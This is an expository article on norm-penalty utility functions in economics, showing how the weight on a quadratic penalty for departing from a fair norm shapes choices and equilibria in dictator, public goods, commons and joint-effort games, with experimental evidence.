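# Utility functions that penalise departures from a fair norm, and how the weight on the penalty changes equilibria

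## What is a utility function that penalises departures from a fair norm?

In economics and game theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The simplest version counts only the person's own money or goods. A utility function that penalises departures from a fair norm also subtracts a penalty when the person's action, or the share they end up with, differs from what they or their community consider fair. A weight sets how much a given departure lowers utility. A person whose weight is zero is selfish, and a person whose weight is very large keeps almost exactly to the norm.

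Economists adopted utility functions of this kind because the simplest assumption, that a person's utility depends only on their own material payoff, kept failing in laboratory experiments. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) call this assumption the "self-interest hypothesis" in their survey of the experiments, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*. It predicts behaviour very well in competitive markets for standard goods, but badly in small games where people bargain, share or contribute to something in common.

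### Payoffs, best responses and four games

Bolton, Brandts and Katok (2000), in *How strategy sensitive are contributions?*, ran one such game with two players and payoffs in Spanish pesetas. Player A picks a contribution from 1 to 6, and each step above 1 costs A 50 pesetas and gives B 200. Player B picks 1 or 2, and picking 2 costs B 250 pesetas and gives A 1,000. A player's material payoff is the money or goods they earn from the game, before counting any concern for fairness.

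Suppose both players care only about that. A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest utility, given what the others do. A's best response is 1 whatever B picks, because each step up would lose A 50 pesetas, and B's best response is 1 for a similar reason. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others', so the only equilibrium here is for both to contribute the minimum. Yet if A picked 6 and B picked 2, each would pay 250 pesetas, receive 1,000 and come out 750 ahead.

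The public goods game extends this dilemma to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, and divides the result equally among them. A selfish player puts in nothing, although the group earns most when everyone puts in everything. Hartig's *Essays on Social Preferences* (2011) reports that when people play once, the majority usually contribute significant amounts and some contribute nothing.

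In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt put the average gift at between 10 and 25 percent of the sum, with gifts clustering at zero and at exactly half.

The ultimatum game gives the second person a veto. If the responder rejects the division the proposer suggests, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the smallest one possible. In practice, the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the total, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time. Since proposers offer more than dictators give, some of their generosity must come from fear of rejection. But many dictators give even though they have no rejection to fear, and this is the most direct reason for adding a norm to the utility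 function.

### The formula

Write π for the player's material payoff. The norm-penalty utility is then

U = γπ − (β/2)(x − m)²

Here x is the player's action or share, and m is the fair norm, the action or share that the player or the community considers fair. The norm weight β measures how heavily the player counts departures from m. The factor γ weights the material payoff and equals 1 unless stated otherwise. The ½ is included for convenience, to cancel the 2 from differentiating the square, so the marginal penalty is β(x − m).

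Because the departure from the norm is squared, the penalty grows faster than the departure itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictator has 100 dollars, the norm is to keep 50, and β is 0.04. The penalty is 2 for keeping 60, 8 for keeping 70, 18 for keeping 80, and 50 for keeping everything. The first ten dollars beyond the fair share add 2 to the penalty, and the last ten add 18. This dictator keeps 75, because beyond that each extra dollar adds more to the penalty than it is worth, whereas a selfish dictator would keep all 100. From here on, "moderation" means choosing something closer to the norm than a selfish player would.

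β is not a pure number, and this causes more trouble than one might expect. If π and x are both in dollars, then (x − m)² is in dollars squared, and β has to be in units of "per dollar" for the penalty to come out in dollars. A β of 0.04 per dollar is a β of 0.0004 per cent. A modeller who switches to cents and keeps the 0.04 has, without meaning to, made the person a hundred times as attached to the norm. Fehr and Schmidt object on similar grounds to the economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, which adds a measure of kindness with no units to a sum of money, so that a change of currency alters how much money the person would give up for kindness. And where x is something other than money, hours of work for instance, β has to convert squared hours into dollars. Nobody can compare the β from one experiment with the β from another before putting both on the same scale.

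The closest published relative of the formula avoids part of this. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), divide the penalty by the total income to be shared. With X for that total, y for the amount a person proposes to keep, and b for their fairness weight, their utility is

V = γy − b(y − m)²/(2X)

which is the formula above with β = b/X. Multiply every sum of money by ten and this penalty grows tenfold, in step with the payoff, whereas with a constant β it would grow a hundredfold. The ratio of b to γ therefore has no units, though each of the two on its own still does. The team measured money in thousands of Norwegian kroner and estimated γ at about 28.4; in single kroner the same estimate would read 0.0284. They need a γ because their statistical model adds a random element to every choice, and γ fixes how strongly money counts against that randomness.

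### What the norm applies to

A modeller using the formula has to decide what x and m stand for, including whether the norm applies to a person's own action or to the division that results. In a dictator game these are the same, because choosing x divides the money. In other games they can differ. Suppose a proposer in an ultimatum game offers 20 dollars out of 100 and the responder refuses. Both get nothing, which is an equal division, so the proposer incurs no penalty under a norm about divisions but still incurs one under a norm about offers. Bolton and colleagues make the same distinction between a concern for how the game turns out and a concern for performing the correct act. Cappelen and colleagues apply their norm to the division.

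### Where the norm comes from

A modeller must also decide whether m is fixed or depends on what other people do. Bolton and colleagues contrast a player who feels obliged to contribute whatever the other does with one who feels obliged only if they expect the other to contribute too. In the first case m is constant, while in the second it rises with the other's expected contribution.

The contrast is similar, but not identical, to the one social scientists draw between injunctive and descriptive norms. An injunctive norm is what people think one ought to do, and a descriptive norm is what people actually do. A model that sets m equal to the average contribution of the others has a descriptive norm. But an injunctive norm can also be conditional ("do your part if the others do theirs"), so a moving m can represent either kind.

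A norm may also depend on the circumstances but not on how generous other people are. In the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, students first invested money, which the experimenters doubled for some and quadrupled for others, and then proposed how to divide the joint proceeds. Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 100 at the low rate, so their investments become 800 and 200, for a total of 1,000. A strict egalitarian thinks the first student's fair share is 500. A libertarian thinks it is 800, because people should keep what they produce. A liberal egalitarian thinks it is 667, because people are responsible for how much they invest but not for their luck with the rate. Each of these rules is a fairness ideal, which is a rule for deciding what division is fair in a given situation, and each gives a different m in the same formula.

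Predictions depend on whether a player has a conditional obligation or simply likes certain divisions, and Bolton and colleagues ran an experiment to distinguish the two. In one treatment, player A could choose how much to contribute if B had contributed. In another, the experimenters gave A the same favourable payoffs whatever B picked, so A was just as well off but owed B nothing. A player who repays contributions should give the minimum in the second treatment, while one who cares about the division should give the same in both. The overall pattern fitted a concern for the division better than a simple norm of repaying contributions. The team point out that the experiment does not show that nobody holds such a norm, and some individuals may well have followed it.

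Results from other games fit a moving norm more easily. Hartig cites a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues in which most players contributed more to a public good when others did. This behaviour fits models of both inequity aversion (a dislike of earning less or more than others) and reciprocity, so it does not settle the question either. In *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso object that standard inequity-aversion models leave no room for preferences that depend on beliefs about others, such as being nice to people one expects to be nice. The same objection applies to any norm-penalty model with a constant m.

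### Whether generosity beyond the norm costs anything

Because the difference from the norm is squared, giving 60 when the fair gift is 50 carries the same penalty as giving 40. Many people will find that odd, and a modeller who agrees can penalise only the shortfall by replacing (x − m)² with zero whenever the player does more than the norm requires.

Whether the utility function penalises giving more than the norm doesn't affect a dictator's choice. Giving more means keeping less money, so a dictator with this utility never exceeds the norm, even without that penalty. The penalty starts to matter when something else gives a player a reason to exceed the norm, such as a project in which high effort is profitable.

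There is some evidence that giving more than a fair norm requires can also breach it. Fehr and Schmidt describe ultimatum games among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where quite a few proposers offered more than half and responders often rejected these offers. In these societies, accepting a large gift creates an open-ended debt and puts the receiver in a subordinate position. The rejections make a two-sided norm seem less strange than it does in a dictator game, but they came from responders, so they are not direct evidence of a penalty in the giver's own utility.

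### How the idea developed

The first models were one-sided. In Gary Bolton's 1991 model, bargainers suffer when they get less than the other player but are indifferent to the gap when they get more. Fehr and Schmidt note that this explains behaviour in the bargaining games Bolton studied but not generosity in dictator games, because someone with these preferences never gains from giving money away.

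Bolton and Ockenfels made the comparison two-sided in *A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition* (1997), which was published in a journal as *ERC* (2000). In their model, utility depends on a player's own payoff and on the player's share of the total. For any given payoff, utility is highest when the share is equal, which means one half with two players and 1/N with N players. A quadratic penalty around the equal share is one specific version of this general form. Bolton and Ockenfels used the model to bring results from ultimatum games, dictator games and competitive markets into one framework.

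Cappelen and colleagues then allowed for several fairness ideals, with equal shares as one of them. People could differ both in the ideal they held and in the weight they gave it. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) lists this model first among norm-dependent utilities, followed by López-Pérez (2008) and Kessler and Leider (2012). In the general version, each outcome has a payoff and a separate score for how socially appropriate it is, and the person trades one off against the other. The quadratic formula is the special case in which the score falls with the square of the distance from m.

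Later work tried to measure the scores and the weight. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), elicited people's shared judgements of which actions are appropriate and used those ratings as the scores in a statistical model of choice. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), used a paid task meant to measure the weight, which is how sensitive each individual is to norms.

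Measuring norms did not satisfy critics, because if norms can differ arbitrarily from one game to the next, a modeller can explain nearly anything by picking the right one. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov concede this worry in their 2021 paper and respond by deriving the norm from the game. For each possible outcome, they add up how much better each player could have done at every other outcome, then sum this dissatisfaction over the players. The norm is the outcome with the smallest total.

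Suppose a dictator divides one dollar and utility equals money. Under the recipe, a dictator who keeps x has dissatisfaction (1 − x)²/2, and the recipient has x²/2. The sum equals (x − ½)² + ¼, which is smallest at an equal split and grows with the square of the distance from it, just as the quadratic penalty does. The match depends on this game and on utility being linear in money, so it does not justify the square in general, but it shows that the square can be derived from a theory as well as assumed.

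### What the penalty stands for

Modellers variously describe the subtracted term as guilt at having taken too much, an internalised duty, or the disapproval a person expects from others. Bolton and colleagues describe norms of cooperation as internalised duties, with people forgoing their own interest out of a sense of obligation. Goerges and Nosenzo, in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, take the third view, that people follow norms to win their social group's approval and avoid its disapproval.

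All of these motives enter the formula as β, so a dictator who gives 25 dollars out of guilt has the same utility function as one who gives 25 dollars for fear of looking greedy. The difference appears only when circumstances change. Expected disapproval should shrink when nobody can see the choice, but guilt and duty need not. Cappelen and colleagues arranged payment so that neither the other participants nor the researchers could tell how much anyone had earned, and the students still offered their counterparts 27 percent of the joint income on average. Fear of disapproval is therefore unlikely to be their only reason for giving. But Hartig cites experiments by Dana and colleagues in which people became less generous when the receivers could not fully observe what they had done. A β estimated under one degree of privacy may therefore be wrong for the same person under another.

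## How does the weight on the norm change one person's choice?

Suppose a dictator divides a sum X and keeps y, and the fair norm is to keep m, which is less than X. The dictator's best choice is the y that makes

U = γy − (β/2)(y − m)²

as large as possible. Keeping one more dollar adds γ to the first term and, at the margin, β(y − m) to the penalty. The net gain is therefore

dU/dy = γ − β(y − m)

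As long as y is below m, this is positive, and the dictator has every reason to keep more. Beyond m the marginal penalty climbs in a straight line while a dollar is still worth γ. The two are equal when β(y − m) = γ, which gives

y* = m + γ/β

The second derivative is −β, so this is a maximum. Only the ratio of γ to β matters: doubling both changes nothing.

The dictator cannot keep more than X, however. If m + γ/β is X or more, the best available choice is to keep everything, and this happens whenever

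β ≤ γ/(X − m)

Economists call a choice at the edge of the allowed range a corner choice, and one strictly inside it an interior choice. A dictator gives something away only if their weight on the norm is above γ/(X − m), which is the threshold for moderation.

If X = 100 dollars, m = 50 and γ = 1, the threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. The dictator keeps 100 dollars when β is 0.02, 75 at 0.04, 60 at 0.1 and 51 at 1.

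Raising β has no effect on the dictator's choice while it stays below 0.02. A dictator with a β of 0.015 keeps all 100 dollars, as a completely selfish one would, even though the penalty lowers their utility by 18.75. Small increases matter most just above the threshold. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.021 gives the recipient about 2.38 dollars more, while the same increase adds 10 cents when β starts at 0.1 and a tenth of a cent when it starts at 1.

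No finite weight produces exact compliance. At the norm, the marginal penalty is zero and an extra dollar still adds γ to utility, so the person always gains by taking slightly more. Doubling β halves the excess over the norm.

The Norwegian students who divided their joint proceeds behaved roughly like this. Cappelen and colleagues report that 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three fairness ideals requires, and only two made choices that the utility function rules out under all three. Thirty-one percent of all offers were zero. They estimate that about 35 percent of the students were below the threshold.

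### Moving the norm instead of the weight

Under the same formula, a dictator's interior choice y* moves one for one with the norm m. Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, uses this property to study campaigns that tell people what others approve of. In Lin's model, a person chooses an action, such as a contribution, and each unit of it costs one unit of money. The best action is the perceived norm minus 1/(2θ), where θ is the weight on the squared departure. Since θ is β/2, this is the same solution, written for what a person gives instead of what they keep.

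Lin lets the action be any number, positive or negative, to keep the algebra simple, which removes the threshold. With a norm of giving 50 dollars and a β of 0.01, the solution is to give minus 50, which in a dictator game would mean taking 50 dollars from the recipient. If gifts cannot go below zero, the one-for-one response to the norm fails for everyone at that limit. A dictator with 100 dollars and a β of 0.015 gives nothing when the norm is to give 50, and still gives nothing when the norm rises to 60. This dictator starts to give only when the norm exceeds 66.7, and gives 13.3 at a norm of 80. A campaign could therefore change what people think is fair and still leave many of their gifts at zero.

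### Why do so many people give exactly half?

If no finite weight leads to exact compliance, nobody with this utility function would split the money equally. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) shows that this problem extends beyond the quadratic penalty. With any smooth utility function in which people care only about money and fairness, every dictator gives less than half, and the only cluster of identical gifts is at zero. In real dictator games, however, 20 to 30 percent of people typically give exactly half.

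Rounding can partly rescue the formula. Suppose the dictator with 100 dollars considers only multiples of ten. Keeping 60 yields 60 − 50β and keeping 50 yields 50, so anyone with a β above 0.2 splits equally, from the moderately fair-minded to the fanatical. That could be a lot of people. The Norwegian students did round. Of their 190 proposals, 184 were multiples of 100 kroner and the other six were multiples of 50. Cappelen and colleagues' statistical model allows only multiples of 50, and it closely reproduces the clusters at zero and at one half.

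Andreoni and Bernheim prefer another explanation, that people also like to look fair. Some dictators who would otherwise give a little less than half give exactly half, so that others won't think them less fair-minded. They tested this with games in which chance sometimes imposed a low gift and the recipient could not tell whether chance or the dictator had chosen it. Their theory predicts a second cluster at the imposed gift, because selfish dictators can give that amount without revealing that they chose it, and the experiment produced one. Rounding explains neither this cluster nor the finding in other experiments that fewer people split equally when they are more anonymous. Rounding and the wish to look fair are probably both at work, and a penalty with a sharp corner at the norm would be a third way to get exact compliance.

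### What happens when the stakes grow?

The solution y* = m + γ/β implies, oddly, that the excess over the norm, γ/β, is a fixed amount of money, whatever the size of the sum. A dictator who takes 25 dollars more than the fair share of 100 dollars also takes 25 dollars more than the fair share of 10,000.

Cappelen and colleagues used this constant weight in their 2005 working paper, before they divided the penalty by X in the published article. With their weight b, the marginal penalty becomes b(y − m)/X, and setting it equal to γ gives

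y* = m + γX/b

Now the excess is a fixed share of the total. The table compares the two versions for a dictator whose norm is an equal split, with γ = 1, β = 0.04 and b = 4. I chose these weights so that both versions give the same result at 100 dollars.

| Sum to divide | Kept, constant weight | Share given | Kept, penalty divided by X | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0% | 30 | 25% |
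| 100 | 75 | 25% | 75 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 525 | 47.5% | 750 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 5,025 | 49.75% | 7,500 | 25% |

With a constant weight, people keep small sums for themselves and split large ones almost equally. This dictator keeps the whole sum if it is 50 dollars or less and shares part of any larger sum.

The threshold changes too. In the published version, the dictator keeps everything when b is at or below γX/(X − m), which depends on the fair share as a fraction of the total but not on the total itself. In the earlier example, the student's fair share of 1,000 kroner was 500 for a strict egalitarian, 667 for a liberal egalitarian and 800 for a libertarian, so the thresholds are 2γ, 3γ and 5γ. With the same b of 4γ, the student would give something away as either kind of egalitarian but nothing as a libertarian.

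Experiments on stakes are strong evidence against the constant weight. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies in which people divided different amounts of real money. In 18 comparisons from dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher, by 0.145 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). In ultimatum games the difference was close to zero, perhaps because proposers with more to lose are more afraid of rejection.

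A constant weight predicts a large change in the opposite direction: someone who gives a quarter of 20 dollars would give nothing out of 5. Dividing by X predicts no change, which is much closer. In a large online experiment at the University of Münster, Hopp found no change in the share that dictators gave, either when the stakes were higher or when the same stakes were expressed in bigger numbers.

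Most of this evidence comes from small sums. The median "high" stake in Larney and colleagues' dictator games was 20 dollars, and in the median study the high stake was only 4.5 times the low one. The effect seemed to grow with the gap between the stakes, and their regression line implies a difference of 0.44 standard deviations when one stake is a hundred times the other. But few studies had gaps that large, and those studies were small. One of them, in Bangladesh, found a very large drop in giving when the game was described one way and no drop when it was described another way.

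*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* covers a wider range of stakes. Participants promised a fraction of a lottery prize of 5, 100 or 1,000 euros to charity before learning whether they had won. The fraction fell as the prize grew, but people still promised roughly 20 percent of the 1,000 euros. The number who promised half hardly changed, while the number who promised the whole prize fell to zero. Nobody whose norm is an equal split would give away everything at any stake, so these donors must have had another norm or another motive, and the norm itself may have shifted as the prize grew. If so, the falling share is weak evidence of how the penalty scales. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes 200 people in seven countries who received 10,000 dollars each and spent over 6,400 of it, on average, on purchases that benefited others. This is hard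 to reconcile with the idea that people are generous only when stakes are small, but a study with only one stake size cannot distinguish the two versions either.

A modeller who wants the share given to fall slightly as the total grows could divide the penalty by X raised to a power a little above one. The excess over the norm would then grow slightly faster than the total. For many purposes this refinement is unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues measured departures in both absolute and relative terms, and the estimated share of students holding each fairness ideal changed by at most a few percentage points. The scaling matters when a modeller applies a weight estimated over 20 dollars to a salary negotiation.

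### A player with a private ideal

Not everyone wants as much as possible of whatever they are choosing. Imagine an amateur musician who would practise two hours a week if left alone, in an orchestra where the norm is six. Practising more than two hours is a chore, and practising less is a disappointment. Write t for the musician's private ideal point and suppose that departing from it costs ½(x − t)². With the penalty for departing from the norm, utility is

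U = −½(x − t)² − (β/2)(x − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − t) + β(x − m) = 0, and collecting the terms in x gives

x* = (t + βm)/(1 + β)

This is a weighted average of the private ideal and the norm, with weights 1 and β. β has no units here because both squares are in the same units. The musician practises 2.8 hours when β is 0.25, 4 hours when β is 1, and 5.2 hours when β is 4.

Another way to write the solution is

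x* = t + [β/(1 + β)](m − t)

which shows that the player closes a fraction β/(1 + β) of the gap between the private ideal and the norm. The fraction doesn't depend on t, so everyone with the same β closes the same fraction. A keen violinist who would happily practise ten hours cuts back to eight at a β of 1, just as the two-hour musician goes up to four. Whether the penalty is two-sided makes a real difference here: if it applied only to practising too little, the violinist would stay at ten. The two started eight hours apart and end up four apart. In general the norm shrinks differences between people by a factor of 1 + β, and the variance by the square of that.

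d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Social Norms with Private Values*, combine this kind of player with the money-seeking dictator. When everyone agrees on the right gift, their model reduces to the dictator's solution, with the same shading below the norm and the same corner at zero. When people disagree, each person's gift starts from their own view of what is right, moves a common fraction of the way towards the average view, and then drops by a common amount because money is attractive. The authors add that the pull of the average view should weaken as disagreement grows. In the terms used here β falls, and people drift back towards their private ideals. The generous then give more and the stingy less.

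Their experiment, with students in Milan, gave each dictator 10 euros and doubled whatever the dictator passed on. Before choosing, dictators saw what a selected group of earlier participants had called the most appropriate gift. Those who saw answers averaging 0.63 euros gave less than those who saw answers averaging 4.32 euros. When the answers still averaged about 4.32 euros but were much more scattered, the average gift did not change, but gifts varied more from person to person. A weaker pull towards the norm, meaning a lower β, would explain the wider spread. But β need not have changed if dictators picked different norms from the scattered answers, because m would then vary between people.

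### Why only one of the two has a threshold

The musician responds to any positive weight, and the first bit of weight has the largest effect. The dictator ignores weights up to 0.02. They respond differently because they give up different amounts by taking a first small step towards the norm.

The musician's loss is at its minimum at the private ideal, where the curve is flat. Moving a few minutes towards the norm adds almost nothing to the loss, while the penalty falls at a rate of β times the gap, so any β above zero makes some move worthwhile. The dictator who keeps all 100 dollars would still gain from another dollar, and giving up the hundredth lowers their utility from money by γ. They give up a dollar only if doing so reduces the penalty by more than γ.

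The threshold returns when a person's private ideal lies outside the allowed range. Suppose someone would ideally keep 140 dollars but has only 100 to divide, and the norm is to keep 50. Then x* is less than 100 only if β is above 0.8. Otherwise, this person too keeps all 100 dollars.

Money as the only private motive does not always produce a threshold either. Suppose a worker earns t for each unit of effort x, and effort costs x²/2. The material payoff is then tx − x²/2, which equals ½t² − ½(x − t)². Apart from a constant, this worker has the musician's utility function, with the most profitable effort, t, as the private ideal. Even a slight attachment to a norm of working harder will raise this worker's effort.

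## What does the weight do when players' choices affect each other?

The dictator and the musician did not have to consider how anyone would react. In most games, a player who moves towards the norm changes what is best for the other players, and their reactions can partly offset the move or add to it. Economists sort games by the direction of this reaction. Actions are strategic complements if a player's best response rises when others do more, and strategic substitutes if it falls. In some games, each player's best action does not depend on what the others do.

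The method is the same in all three cases. With a fixed norm m, a player whose choice is interior picks the x at which

marginal material payoff = β(x − m)

The left side is what one more unit adds to the player's earnings, which may depend on what the others do. Solving for x gives the player's best response, and solving all players' equations together gives the Nash equilibrium.

### Independent choices: a public good

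Suppose each member of a group playing the public goods game has 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays r tokens to each member, with r less than one. A member who puts in one more token gives up 1 and gets back r, for a net loss of 1 − r. Setting −(1 − r) equal to β(x − m) gives

x* = m − (1 − r)/β

if β is above (1 − r)/m, and zero otherwise. This is the dictator's solution again, with 1 − r as the price of complying. The others' contributions do not appear in it. They make the player richer, but by the same amount whatever the player puts in.

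With r = 0.4 and a norm of contributing all 20 tokens, a player contributes only if β is above the threshold of 0.03. A player contributes 10 tokens when β is 0.06 and 15 when it is 0.12. Four players with weights of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 therefore contribute 0, 0, 10 and 15, for a total of 25. If the second player's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the total rises to 35, and the other three players' contributions stay the same.

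Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger (2011), in *Weak moral motivation leads to the decline of voluntary contributions*, derive this result for a general convex penalty. Each player has a contribution that is best whatever the others do (a dominant strategy), and it is always below the player's moral ideal. The paper's equations also imply that if every player's ideal is fixed, repeating the game does not change what players contribute, even if they look ahead, because no one's contribution in one round can affect anyone's in later rounds. In experiments, however, average contributions usually decline from round to round, so the team let the ideal respond to what others have contributed.

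Kessler and Leider's *Norms and Contracting* (2012) uses a public good game in which player 1 earns 10(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − 50. A selfish player picks 5, but the pair do best if each picks 10. With a norm of 10, the best action is (10 + 10β)/(2 + β), which is 7.5 when β is 2. Here too, the best action does not depend on the partner's action, but there is no threshold for β to pass, and any positive value has some effect, as it did for the musician.

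### Substitutes: a commons

Suppose two people fish in the same lake. Each unit of catch is worth 120 minus the total catch, so a person who catches x earns x(120 − total catch). Their combined earnings are highest when they catch 60 in total, and the norm is for each to catch 30.

For user 1, the marginal material payoff is 120 − 2x₁ − x₂. Setting it equal to β(x₁ − 30) gives the best response

x₁ = (120 + 30β − x₂)/(2 + β)

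which falls as x₂ rises. The more the other user takes, the less another unit is worth. If both users have the same β, they take the same amount, and putting x₁ = x₂ = x* gives

x* = (120 + 30β)/(3 + β)

When a is 120 and b is 1, two selfish users take 40 each. This matches the general formulas in *Defaults* (2024), an experiment on shared resources, where selfish use is a/(b(n + 1)) and the joint optimum is a/(2bn) for n users. Two users whose β is 3 take 35 each, halfway between the selfish amount and the norm.

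A person with this weight would cut back further, to 34, if the other user took 40 regardless. But when both cut back, every remaining unit is worth more, so each has a reason to take a little more.

Users who don't care about the norm respond more strongly when others take less. When a selfish user shares the lake with a norm-follower whose β is 3, the selfish user's best response is to take half of whatever the norm-follower leaves out of 120. If the norm-follower takes 34, the selfish user takes 43. The norm-follower then drops to 33.4, the selfish user goes up slightly again, and the two settle at 33.3 and 43.3. Compared with two selfish users, the norm-follower takes 6.7 units less and the selfish user takes 3.3 more, which offsets half of the norm-follower's restraint.

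The norm-follower takes less next to a selfish user (33.3) than next to another norm-follower (35). The selfish user's large catch makes fishing less worthwhile for everyone, and the penalty depends only on the distance from the fixed norm of 30, so it doesn't shrink when the other user takes too much. Most people would expect the reverse, with the fair-minded user feeling entitled to take more from someone who takes too much.

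#### More users, more leakage

In larger groups, the other users take more of what a norm-follower leaves in the lake. Suppose one of n users takes x and the rest are selfish. In equilibrium, each of the others takes (120 − x)/n. If the norm-follower leaves one more unit, each of the n − 1 others takes 1/n more, so together they take (n − 1)/n of it. That is half with two users, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten, so with nine selfish users only a tenth of each extra unit stays in the lake.

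Widespread restraint is also harder to sustain with more users. If all n users have the same β, they close β/(n + 1 + β) of the gap between selfish use and the norm. A β of 3 closes half of the gap with two users but only a third with five. Overuse also grows with the number of users. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (2021) analyses a similar commons with a resource of size one, in which each selfish user takes 1/(n + 1). Together, four users take 80 percent of the resource and nine take 90 percent. Under the *Defaults* formula, the best total remains half the level that exhausts the resource.

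These results assume that selfish users know about the restraint or have time to discover it. In a single anonymous encounter, a selfish user who expects the other to be selfish too takes 40. A norm-follower who expects the other to take 40 takes 34, so the total is 74 instead of 76.7. The loss from offsetting is therefore likely to be greater among neighbours who have watched each other for years than among strangers in a laboratory.

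The same algebra describes Cournot competition between two firms that sell an identical product at a price of 120 minus total output and have no costs. Here 30 is the amount each firm would produce in a cartel, so a norm of restraint between the firms means keeping prices high. The formula does not account for whether the norm is fair to customers.

### Complements: a joint project

Kessler and Leider also use a game in which each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Player 1 earns

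3x₁x₂ − 2x₁² + 25

and player 2 earns the same with the subscripts swapped. Effort runs from 0 to 6. Both players earn most if both choose 6, and this is the norm.

A selfish player's best response is three quarters of the partner's effort. Two selfish players therefore cannot settle at any positive level, since each would want to do a little less than the other, and they end up at zero. (The participants could choose only whole numbers, which adds selfish equilibria at 1 and 2; the solutions below allow fractions.)

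With the penalty, the condition is 3x₂ − 4x₁ = β(x₁ − 6), so the best response is

x₁ = (3x₂ + 6β)/(4 + β)

and two players with the same β choose

x* = 6β/(1 + β)

Effort is 3 when β is 1, and 4.8 when β is 4. Again there is no threshold.

Most of that 3 comes from the interaction. If the partner stayed at zero, a player with a β of 1 would choose only 1.2. When both players have this weight, each one's effort makes the other's more productive, so both keep raising their effort until they reach 3.

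A selfish player paired with a norm-follower also works. If the norm-follower's effort is 1.2, the selfish player's best response is 0.9. The norm-follower then goes up to 1.74, the selfish player to about 1.3, and they settle at roughly 2.2 and 1.6. The selfish player ends up working at more than half the level of two norm-followers paired together, purely for the money.

Kessler and Leider use this mechanism to hypothesise about unenforceable handshake agreements, which they suppose create a norm, so that people lose utility by doing less than they agreed. Only people who are sensitive to the norm should respond to the handshake in games with independent choices, but in games with complements, selfish people should respond too if they expect their partners to. Their clearest example is a two-player pricing game in which the lower bidder earns their own bid and the higher bidder earns nothing.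 A selfish player who expects the partner to bid 20 bids 19. If a handshake leads that player to expect 60, they bid 59, even though they don't care about the agreement itself.

This again depends on beliefs. A selfish player who thinks that nobody keeps handshake agreements has no reason to move. Amplification can therefore fail even in a group with many norm-followers, if other players can't recognise them.

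### How strongly do players respond to each other?

A single formula covers all three games. Start from a player's condition for the best action and let the partner's action rise by a small amount. The partner's extra unit changes the player's marginal material payoff by some amount, the cross-effect. The player then adjusts x until the condition holds again. Each unit of adjustment changes the marginal material payoff by the player's own curvature, which measures how fast the return to one's own action falls, and changes the marginal penalty by β. The slope of the best response is therefore

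slope = cross-effect / (own curvature + β)

| Game | Cross-effect | Own curvature | Slope if selfish | Slope with a weight on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commons | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 at β = 3 |
| Joint project | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 at β = 1 |

β appears only in the denominator. A fixed norm therefore makes players less responsive to each other, whether their actions are substitutes or complements, and it can't turn one kind into the other. A player with an enormous β does the same thing whatever anyone else does.

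The slope also determines how much the players' reactions offset or amplify the weight's effect. Suppose two players acquire the same weight. Each makes the initial move they would make if the other stood still, and then they keep reacting to each other's changes. If the slope s is between −1 and 1, each player's total move is the initial move divided by 1 − s. In the commons, s is −0.2, so an initial move of 6, from 40 down to 34, shrinks to 6/1.2 = 5. In the joint project, s is 0.6, so an initial move of 1.2, from 0 up to 1.2, grows to 1.2/0.4 = 3.

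In the joint project, a higher β has two opposing effects on effort. It draws each player towards 6, and it weakens the feedback between them. The amplification factor is 4 when β is close to zero, 2.5 when β is 1 and 1.6 when β is 4. The first effect outweighs the second, so effort always rises with β, but the first small increases in β raise it much more than later ones.

The effect of changing one user's weight also depends on who else in the group has already changed. If one of two selfish users of the commons is given a β of 3, total use falls from 80 to 76.7. If the other is then given the same weight, it falls to 70, a drop twice as large. This is partly because a selfish partner raises their own use by half of what the other gives up, while a partner with a β of 3 raises it by only a fifth. The second user also has further to come down, having raised their use when the first cut back.

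In the joint project, unlike at the lake, the first player to change has the larger effect. Giving one of two selfish players a β of 1 raises total effort from 0 to 3.8, and giving it to the other as well adds only 2.2. Someone who could persuade only a limited number of people would therefore choose one player in each of many joint projects, but everyone at a single lake.

#### A test among fishing communities

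A fixed norm cannot change the sign of the slope, so assuming one gives a testable prediction. *What motivates common pool resource users?* (Velez, Stranlund and Murphy, 2009) reports a commons game with 420 people in Colombian communities that live mainly from small-scale fishing. Participants played ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, they chose how much to extract, from 0 to 8 units, and stated how much they expected the other four to take in total. Selfish players would each take 6 units in equilibrium, but the group would earn most if each took 1.

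People took 4.6 units on average, 1.4 less than in the selfish equilibrium. They expected the other four to take 15.4 units in total, but the others took 18.3. A selfish person takes more when they expect others to take less from the lake, so the 1.4-unit gap understates how far people were from selfish behaviour. They took 2.5 units less than the selfish best response to their own expectations.

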